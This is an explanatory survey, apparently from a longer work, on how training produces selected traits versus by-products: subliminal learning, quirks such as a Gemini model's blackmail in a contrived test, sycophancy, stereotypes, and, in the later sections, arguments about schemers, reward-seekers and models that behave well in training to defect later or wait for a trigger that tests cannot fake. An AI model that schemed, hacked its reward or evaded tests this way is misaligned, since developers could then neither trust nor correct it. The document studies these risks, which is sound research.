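Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer of this kind should be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument in a few equations. Suppose the teacher takes a small step Δ from the shared weights, which gives it some trait. Its outputs on the student's training inputs then change by about JΔ, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. If the student lowers the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

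δ = η JᵀJΔ.

The product of the two steps shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points at least partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's outputs on these inputs have changed. If the teacher's step was a gradient descent step on a loss for the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

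Suppose a model's preference depends on a weight a, while the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The teacher's a rises by 0.1. A student trained by gradient descent to match the teacher's new numbers raises both weights by 0.05, so it acquires half of the teacher's change in preference. If the numbers had depended on a − b, the student would have raised a by 0.05 and lowered b by the same amount, and it would still have acquired half of the change.

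A different base model might compute its numbers from b − a. To match an output that is 0.1 higher, it would lower a by 0.05, which moves it away from the preference, so the guarantee requires a shared starting point. Blank and colleagues found that the vectors that helped a model predict its own numbers were much less reliable for predicting another model's numbers.

The proof also assumes small changes and a single step by the student. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from different weights, where the slopes may have changed, so those steps are not guaranteed to point towards the teacher. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students were worse at acquiring the teacher's skill when the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting weights.

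The proof also does not predict how much of a trait will transfer. In one of Zhang and Chen's tests, the teacher had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and students were trained only on its outputs for handwritten digits. A small ordinary network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while small convolutional networks acquired almost none. Blank and colleagues found that language models learned the teacher's preference when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. A few weights had such large gradients that they dominated the plain updates and masked the weak signal, and Adam's rescaling reduced their influence. Subliminal learning also appeared only when the researchers trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA, and not when they trained all the weights. A by-product that the theory permits can therefore be too small to notice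 until developers change the optimizer.

### Quirks that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models that had undergone only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on many safety tests. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda described a search for the source of three quirks in these models. Gemini often doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

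The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, using either the original answers, which came from two non-Google models, or new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blackmail and confusion about the date appeared only after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, so these quirks came largely from that model. Distress fell after training on the Olmo 3 prompts, whichever model had answered them, so it seems to have had a different cause.

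Next, they looked for the prompts responsible. They found 734 prompts with an answer that mentioned a date and 540 with an answer that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with the original ones removed the confusion about the date, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting these prompts instead had almost no effect.

Underdetermination can explain the difference. Deleting the examples that show the quirk leaves data that fit both a model with the quirk and one without it. Training on the same teacher's other answers may then favour the model with the quirk. Replacing the deleted examples with ones that show different behaviour adds data that a model with the quirk would fit less well.

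Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The student doubted the date less often than its teacher but blackmailed more often, so it did not simply copy each trait. Engels and Nanda could not tell whether the quirks returned because the remaining answers suggested a certain persona or because the filters had missed milder examples. If the answers suggested a persona, a quirk that survives filtering is a by-product of imitating the teacher's other answers. If the filters missed milder examples, the loss still directly favours a mild form of the quirk, and only the stronger form is a by-product.

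*Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeated the blackmail experiment with open models from different companies. Google's Gemma 4 was the teacher and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 the student.

| Student's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No training on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with those 844 answers rewritten by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

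Another experiment in the same work used a Qwen teacher that often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. A filter found only four answers related to China among 20,000 and removed them. A small Llama model trained on the rest denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model reduced the rate to around 5%. Adding the same questions with Qwen's answers instead raised it to 48%.

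Supplying better answers therefore works much better than deleting bad ones, but developers have to know which prompts need new answers. The choice was obvious for questions about China. Researchers found the less obvious link between role-play and blackmail by guessing which groups of prompts might matter and retraining the model for each guess.

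## How to tell a by-product from a selected trait

Engels and Nanda traced Gemini's blackmail to a set of role-play answers by replacing those answers and retraining the model. Most research on the inner workings of models examines only the finished model, where a selected trait and a by-product can look the same. If Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection is right, even a complete history could not show which of two inseparable traits selection favoured.

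### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Piattelli-Palmarini set out their argument in the 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Sober reconstructs it in four steps. If selection favoured pumping blood but not the heart's thumping noise, then pumping would have spread even if hearts were silent, and the noise would not have spread if hearts pumped nothing. Such claims about what would have happened can be true only if a mind chooses between the traits or general laws determine which traits succeed. Natural selection has no mind. There are also no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the rest of the animal and its surroundings.

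In a reply to critics for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that when two traits occur together, one of them may cause an animal's success, and that scientists can find out which. They object that the theory of natural selection doesn't explain the difference. They say the traits are easier to tell apart in domestic animals because anyone can ask the breeders, who wanted more milk or better wool and also got floppy ears and curly tails.

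Sober thinks this concedes the point, because a claim about selection for a trait is just a claim about causes. Dependence on context doesn't rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. Experiments can separate the traits. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try the whisky and the ice separately, and geneticists can disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

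As Sober (2008) points out, Fodor accepted that a sorting toy can select marbles for being round and not for being red, even when all the round ones are red. He held that the toy's known mechanism determines which property it selects for, and that the theory of natural selection specifies no comparable mechanism. Neural network training, like the toy, has a known mechanism. Engineers write the update rule and can compute how a small change to any weight would affect the loss. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the history of life.

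Sometimes, though, the experiment will show no difference between two rules, which means the objective did not select one over the other. For example, judging the four tasted mangoes by colour gives the same result as judging them by softness.

### Five tests on a small network

A network with two weights shows how the available tests work and how they can mislead. In training, its inputs x₁ and x₂ are either both 1 or both −1, and the correct output is the same number. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its squared-error loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If the weights start at (0.9, −0.1), gradient descent raises both by the same amount and ends at (1, 0), where the network relies entirely on x₁.

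| Test | Result in this network | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trait and measure the loss | Setting w₁ to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1 | Whether training could have found an equally good network without the trait |
| Retrain with the supposed cause changed and the objective fixed | Starting at (−0.1, 0.9) gives a network that relies on x₂, also with zero loss | Whether other causes could produce the same trait |
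| Compare with the untrained network | w₁ was already larger than w₂ by 1 | Whether training would keep the trait if it were costly |
| Repeat with other random seeds | Some runs rely more on x₁, others on x₂ | Why a trait recurs, if it does, since all runs share the same inductive bias |
| Follow the trait through training | The difference between the weights stays at 1 while the loss falls | Which of several simultaneous changes lowered the loss |

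The objective selected for weights that add up to 1, and the starting weights explain why the network relies on x₁. Someone who only removed w₁ and saw the loss rise could easily have concluded, wrongly, that training selected for x₁ over x₂. Large models can likewise depend on their attention sinks, even though models with a suitable gate perform as well without them.

The result of a removal test also depends on which data is used to measure the loss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined three small language models in which narrow fine-tuning had added a constant shift to the internal activity. Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, but lowered it on ordinary pretraining text in two of them, so fine-tuning had favoured a change that made those two models worse at their original task.

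Tests that track a trait over training can be misleading when they rely on checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved partway through a run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete training runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints were consistently worse. Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint is an unfinished model. A trait missing from it might have appeared if the run had been planned to end there.

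### Structures without a history

Naomi Saphra studies how language models develop during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticised the habit of looking only at finished models. For centuries, Europeans believed that a small bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and gladly fed the chick. Without knowing how cuckoos evolved, they could not easily see that the cuckoo was tricking the bird. Saphra thinks researchers tell similar stories when they find an orderly pattern inside a model and assume that the model uses it.

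The pattern may instead be a side effect of training. It may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training and later lost its function. Removing the pattern doesn't always show whether it has a function, because removal puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis on checkpoints from throughout training. Saphra's team did this with the copies of BERT that had settled in different basins, to rule out the possibility that the runs in one group were just slower and would all later join the other. Three years after the essay, most research of this kind still treated the trained model as static, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

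But watching a trait develop cannot establish what it does. Saphra draws a comparison with antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by exposing bacteria to the drug. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-authored, reports this kind of experiment on BERT. During pretraining, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model improves sharply on grammar tests. The researchers added a loss term that penalised or rewarded such attention. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

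| Grammatical attention | Loss in predicting words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Penalising grammatical attention throughout training made the model worse at predicting words and at grammar, which is good evidence that the attention pattern is useful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the penalty also stops heads from attending to grammatically related words for any other purpose. Comparing models trained from different seeds would not have revealed that the pattern is useful, because models with more grammatical attention were not more capable. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount, and every ordinary run had enough.

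The 3,000-step penalty is the most informative about timing because training then continued with the ordinary objective. This temporary penalty led to a slightly lower loss, though the advantage disappeared in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy early in training. If so, the objective favours having grammatical attention, but developing it early is a by-product of how networks learn and may even slow them down.

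### Where cognitive biases come from

Language models make many of the errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. In the framing effect, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. People wrote much of the text in both pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the errors could come from either stage. Earlier findings were mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which errors common in early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which fine-tuning introduced biases that the pretrained model had lacked.

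Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version meant to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

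A model's 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers then asked which way of grouping the models fitted these positions better. One of their measures was the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The researchers also computed it from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios.

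| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model fitted better on every measure than grouping them by fine-tuning data, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. But the groups overlap heavily. Across the 32 biases, models with different pretraining were on average only 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining. Fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect on the scenario scores.

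"Pretraining" also covers several possible causes. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, and the experiment could not vary these separately. The researchers got the same pattern with models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Those two have much more similar designs, so architecture is a less likely explanation. Their fine-tuning also trained all the weights, whereas the main experiment used LoRA as a shortcut.

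The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, show that both stages can be necessary. On logically valid arguments, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The bias did not appear until fine-tuning, so testing only the pretrained models would have missed it, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

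Knowing which training stage a bias comes from does not show whether that stage selected for it. Pretraining favours accurate imitation, so reproducing an error that is common in human writing could lower the loss, just as copying a common misspelling does. The error could also be a by-product of the way a network processes numbers or wording. To find out, researchers could remove a bias from a pretrained model and measure the loss on its pretraining text, or remove biased reasoning from the text and pretrain again. Itzhak and colleagues did not pretrain any models because of the cost.

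### Stereotypes and sycophancy

The evidence for selection is better for social stereotypes. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested over 780 checkpoints for a preference between paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. They also measured how strongly the words in each sentence were associated in the pretraining text, using

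PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))],

which is positive if words u and v appear together more often than chance would produce. In untrained models, these associations did not predict which sentence a model preferred. From step 2,000 onwards they did, in both model families the researchers examined. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model's general language ability was also improving quickly, and later stages changed it little.

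Since learning which words occur together lowers the prediction loss, training probably selected for these preferences. Changing the data gave less clear results. Yahia and colleagues compared models pretrained on 25 datasets. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. This comparison had only one model per dataset. In a separate set of ten models that differed only in their seeds, overall scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. Many of the differences between datasets could therefore be due to chance.

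Sycophancy seems to come mostly from later training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models questions with misleading cues, such as a user's wrong guess, a distracting argument or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the answer the cue suggested when it was included.

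| Model family | Pretrained only | After instruction and alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A pretrained model that answers fewer plain questions correctly has fewer chances to change its answer, but this is unlikely to explain differences of 25-fold or more. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained models had the tendency internally but didn't act on it. They found only a weak trace of it in the four families other than Qwen.

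Qwen may be an exception because of its pretraining data. Its developers used earlier instruction-trained Qwen models to filter that data and write some of it, so the pretrained model may have picked up the habit from those earlier models. Comparing the checkpoints cannot test this explanation.

How early sycophancy appears depends on how researchers measure it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often a model gives way under pressure and which questions it gives way on. One model, K2-Horizon, often gave way from its earliest available checkpoint. But in the three model families the study followed through pretraining, the questions on which models gave way bore little resemblance to those on which the finished model did. On a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means the finished model's pattern, the score never exceeded 0.15 during pretraining.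 In one version of OLMo-3 7B, it reached 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.92 after training on preferences between answers. Someone who tracked only the average rate might have concluded that the finished model's habit formed much earlier than it did.

These studies show where in training the change occurs, but not which trait the later training selected. Human raters or a preference model may have favoured agreement itself, as GPT-4o's users apparently did with their clicks. Training may instead have favoured attention to what users want, with agreement arising as a by-product. Retraining on preference data in which the most helpful answer often contradicts the user would help distinguish these explanations.

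### One picture, two networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, showed this with small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. The activity of each internal unit across those positions also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the image.

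One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed the networks' weights and occasionally added units and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the finished network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

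In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can make the mouth taller or close one eye. The other network shows no symmetry until its output layer, and changing a weight usually distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what could be one shared idea, and entangled because those pieces interfere with one another.

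Both networks would get the same score on the final picture, so that score cannot explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and the skull inherited that structure. Symmetry may well have been a selected trait in those ancestors, because people tend to like symmetrical pictures. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the skull picture, without those earlier stages.

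But the two methods differ in more than the order of discovery, since Picbreeder also had human judges, networks that grew over time and a different algorithm. In an older experiment, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people guiding the search, and got networks with more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

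Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but they describe their experiments as a toy case and discuss several objections. One is that a messy network might look orderly if researchers examined combinations of units instead of single ones. The disorder remained when they tried this, and it also remained in networks built only from ReLUs. They leave open whether more data would help. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might develop a single representation of symmetry, but nobody has yet run that experiment on these networks.

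The most serious obstacle to generalising from the skull network seems to be that it never faces new cases. It trains on every pixel it will ever have to draw, so a shared rule for both sides gives it no advantage. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and a rule that works in many contexts lowers its loss. Training should therefore put some pressure on language models to share rules across contexts, though perhaps little on rare topics.

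The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single method for adding. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it might have learned either one general method or enough separate methods to cover both cases. Disabling whatever a model uses to add up pencils would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because a model with a single method should then fail on chickens too.

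## What inductive biases imply about the goals of advanced AI

Two AI systems could behave equally well in training while pursuing different goals, just as two networks can draw the same skull in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, compares developers to a child who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the company for themselves, but all will try to make a good impression. Similarly, a capable model could be aligned, pursuing what its developers intended; a reward-seeker, pursuing a high score; or a schemer, behaving well in training as a means to later goals that its developers did not intend.

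Joe Carlsmith examined these possibilities at length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. One of its examples is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins.

| Type of model | What it pursues | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | gold coins in the current task | coins are its goal |
| Model with a misgeneralised goal | round gold objects in the current task | every round gold object in training is a coin |
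| Reward-seeker | reward in the current task | coins earn reward |
| Schemer | some long-term goal, such as having as many coins as possible for ever | a good score protects its goal and gives it influence later |

Here, a model "pursues" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that it predicts will bring that outcome about. This doesn't imply that the network has a separate part that stores a goal.

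All four models earn full reward on these tasks, so the objective does not select one over another. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, chance and how closely real rewards match what developers want.

### Two routes to scheming

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that schemers are the default result of machine learning. It makes this argument separately for training with high path dependence and training with low path dependence. Tests may not reveal a schemer, because it could wait for an event that developers cannot fake. For example, it could behave well until it saw the factors of a certain very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find.

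In the argument for high path dependence, the model first acquires simple goals that roughly match the objective, such as collecting round gold objects. It then learns enough about the world to understand that it is in training and what its training rewards. Using this knowledge would raise its score. If a small change made its existing goals long-term, the model would try to score well now so that it could pursue them later. Once it scores as well as it can, training has nothing left to correct, so the unintended goals remain.

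The weakest step is the claim that making the goals long-term is the easiest change. The commenter Robert Kirk replied that a model that understands the objective could adopt it directly, which seems an equally small change. Carlsmith adds that gradient descent moves in small steps and follows only changes that raise the reward. Deleting the last three words of "Collect gold coins in this task" makes it a long-term goal, but a model that starts to care slightly about next week's coins doesn't collect any more today, so the gradient may not favour the first step. Carlsmith does not rule out a gradual route, since networks have very many weights that could change together.

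A model could also acquire long-term goals for some other reason and begin to scheme once it understood its situation. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks it lacks a good explanation of why the goals would be ambitious and extend beyond the current task. Developers may create such goals themselves, since they want models to carry out long projects and already train them to refuse help with a bomb even if it would not go off for decades.

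The argument for low path dependence compares how simple the finished models are and how much computation they need. Hubinger considers it more robust than the argument for high path dependence because it does not require tracking a complicated sequence of events.

When asked for probabilities, Hubinger guessed there was about a 90% chance that scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely would eventually produce schemers, and about a 70% chance that scaling up language modelling would. Hubinger asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously. They summarise a judgement about an inductive bias that no experiment had measured.

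### Counting, simplicity and speed

Carlsmith separates three arguments that compare finished models.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Other types of model need fairly specific goals to score well. A very wide range of long-term goals can motivate scheming. | Other things equal, training probably produces a schemer. |
| Simplicity | Training favours simpler models. A schemer can have any of many long-term goals, including very simple ones. | Training favours schemers. |
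| Speed | A schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to defect. Training favours models that do not spend computation on this. | Training favours the other types. |

All three assume that scheming would work, in the sense that scoring well now really would help a model pursue its goals later.

The strict form of the counting argument treats every model that scores well as equally likely. Carlsmith doubts this assumption, since types of model differ in ways that may matter to training. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a stranger who ate out probably had Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is little evidence of where he ate. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, that majority could matter little. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the candidates, 100 steps are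 enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run has far more.

Carlsmith therefore relies on a weaker version, which he calls "hazy." He argues that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. This argument does not give a probability of scheming.

The simplicity argument depends on how much simpler a schemer could be than a model that pursues human values. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between types. Human values are complicated and take a long description, but Carlsmith points out that a schemer also has to understand what its developers want in order to satisfy them in training. Both models therefore need that knowledge, and a schemer can be simpler only in how it specifies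 which part of its knowledge serves as the goal.

The saving from having a simpler goal may be tiny. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), any of which could become its goal. A 50-bit label can identify any one of them. If each bit takes one weight, the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 of the model's trillion weights.

How much 50 bits matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other work, the version Carlsmith finds most convincing, then 50 weights hardly count. If training resembles random sampling, each extra bit can halve a solution's probability, and 50 bits could change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Even that advantage would be easily outweighed by a small difference in the two models' scores. In the free-energy formula, an average loss lower by one ten-millionth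 outweighs 50 bits after a billion examples. Small differences in simplicity could therefore decide between goals that tie exactly, but probably not between goals that earn even slightly different scores.

A strong preference for simple goals would also mean that, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a model with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this odd implication, and most stories about schemers give them goals somehow connected to their training. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal and reward itself also become more likely, because training makes both prominent.

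The speed argument favours the other types over schemers, but its strength depends on the training method. A reward that ignores the length of a model's reasoning does little to penalise extra reasoning directly. A schemer could also rely on quick habits for most tasks and consider its long-term plans only occasionally. But its extra reasoning might need extra machinery, which would make it more complex as well as slower.

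Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a schemer could lose the computation that makes it scheme. A schemer needs something like a rule to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If seeking reward is always the best plan in training, that condition never affects behaviour and might disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. However, a computation that never affects the output receives no gradient, so gradient descent would not remove it directly. Weight decay could, as could updates that reuse its weights for something else.

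### What to count

In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same counting would predict that neural networks always overfit, memorising their training data and failing on new cases. In the seven-input experiment by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2⁶⁴ functions fit all 64 training examples, but only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the 64 test examples right. Someone who counted functions would have predicted failure, but the networks with the stronger simplicity bias generalised well to simple targets.

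Defenders of the counting argument reply that this objection relies on counting the wrong things. Simple functions take up more of the possible weight settings, so counting by volume of weights predicts good generalisation, as does treating functions with shorter descriptions as more likely. This reply seems right, but it no longer relies on the list of goals that made the argument intuitive. Carlsmith had already noted that the space of possible goals needs a measure instead of a simple count.

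Weighting goals by simplicity can reverse the conclusion reached by counting them equally. Suppose an aligned model's goal takes 20 bits to describe, there are 1,024 scheming goals, and a goal of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L). If each scheming goal also takes 20 bits, a schemer is 1,024 times as likely as an aligned model. If each takes 30 bits, the two are equally likely, and if each takes 40 bits, the aligned model is 1,024 times as likely. Counting the goals equally would favour scheming by 1,024 to one in every case. The extra bits can also come from any machinery that scheming requires, since that adds to the description too.

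Neither side has such a measure for the goals of a real model. Sampling random weights works for small yes-or-no functions, but it does not produce models that plan. For goals, the relevant volume is therefore the set of weights that training can reach from a pretrained model. Researchers would have to estimate how much of that volume corresponds to each type of goal, and there is no agreed way to identify a goal from a network's weights. Comparing the local learning coefficients of two trained models would avoid the sampling, but researchers would first need an aligned model and a schemer that score equally well and that they could tell apart.

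Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes the assumption that all functions or goals are equally likely, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Networks generalise well to cases like those in training. Aligned models and schemers would behave alike on such cases, so good generalisation there doesn't show which of the two a network's inductive bias favours.

### The behavioral selection model

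Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model combines these biases with selection. It predicts that a motivation will be influential if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motivation, or if the implicit priors favour it.

To apply the model, one draws a graph of what causes what during training. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a preference model. Higher reward on an answer gives the motivations behind it more influence on the finished system. One then works out what each motivation would lead the agent to do and how much reward that would earn. If some tests are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code will fail them, so it earns less than an agent that also wants to pass faulty tests.

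Whether training strengthens a motivation depends partly on what the agent can do. For example, an agent might be motivated to get a high number in the file that records its rewards. If its best way to do this is to pass the tests, training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, doing so does not strengthen the motivation.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three types of motivation that could earn the maximum reward in this model.

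- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else close to the cause of their own selection, such as influence over the deployed system.
- Schemers want something that their influence would bring about later, so they seek influence as a means.
- Mixtures of narrow drives can cover every training situation between them. An agent might try to pass tests when it writes code and to sound agreeable when it chats.

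When the three earn the same reward, selection alone does not determine which one training produces. A bias toward simplicity may favour the first two, since a single goal can cover every situation. A bias toward speed favours narrow drives, which require less reasoning. The number of possible long-term goals favours schemers, though this argument has the usual problems of counting arguments. Mixtures of drives should do worse when training keeps introducing new situations, because the agent has no drive suited to them. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few drives may be enough.

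Aligned motivations are missing from the list because real rewards contain mistakes, and exploiting a mistake earns more reward than doing what the developers intended. They remain possible because training stops well short of the maximum reward, and many current models finish it without having tried some of the cheating that would have earned more. Aligned motivations could also start with a large advantage if pretraining or the developers' written instructions make them prominent. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis that the evidence favours less can still end up the most probable if its prior probability was high enough.

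The types also contain rivals that training may not separate. In reinforcement learning, the update for an action depends on its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, a model that wants reward for the whole task and one that wants a high return for its current action behave in the same way. They could differ if it took many cooperating actions to seize power, since the second model has no direct interest in what its other actions achieve.

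Attempts to remove one type of goal can select for another. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would take the reward, even if the developers then refused to release the model. A model that wanted influence after release would decline. Training a model until it passes such tests may produce an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

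The behavioral selection model is least informative when path dependence is strong. It compares how well different motivations would do, but a motivation that appears first and earns full reward may leave no pressure for any other to develop. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that arguments about how training unfolds also bear on the outcome, but their graph does not represent these arguments. A framework that Puria (2026) summarises in *Puria's Shortform* also gives early motivations an advantage, because highly rewarded behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of others in the same context, and the effect spreads to similar tasks. Using either model for prediction would require knowing which motivations a system has when reinforcement learning begins.

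### Goals learned in mazes and games

The first clear evidence about unintended goals came from small game-playing agents. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent was rewarded in training for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent still moved competently but towards the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

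*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coin agent together with a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital had taken an X-ray. The two failures have different causes. The classifier's shortcut probably improved its score, as reliance on ink marks did for the skin-cancer classifier. Running to the right earned the agent no more than seeking the coin would have, so inductive bias or chance explains its goal. This shows that an unintended goal can arise even when it earns no more reward than the intended one. However, the coin agent had no concept of its training, so it could not have been a schemer.

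Brown and Young studied how earlier training affects such goals. Their agents crossed small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal and another 96 on two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes that had never appeared as goals.

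The agents' choices between two objects were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training determined what an agent should do with two objects. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often.

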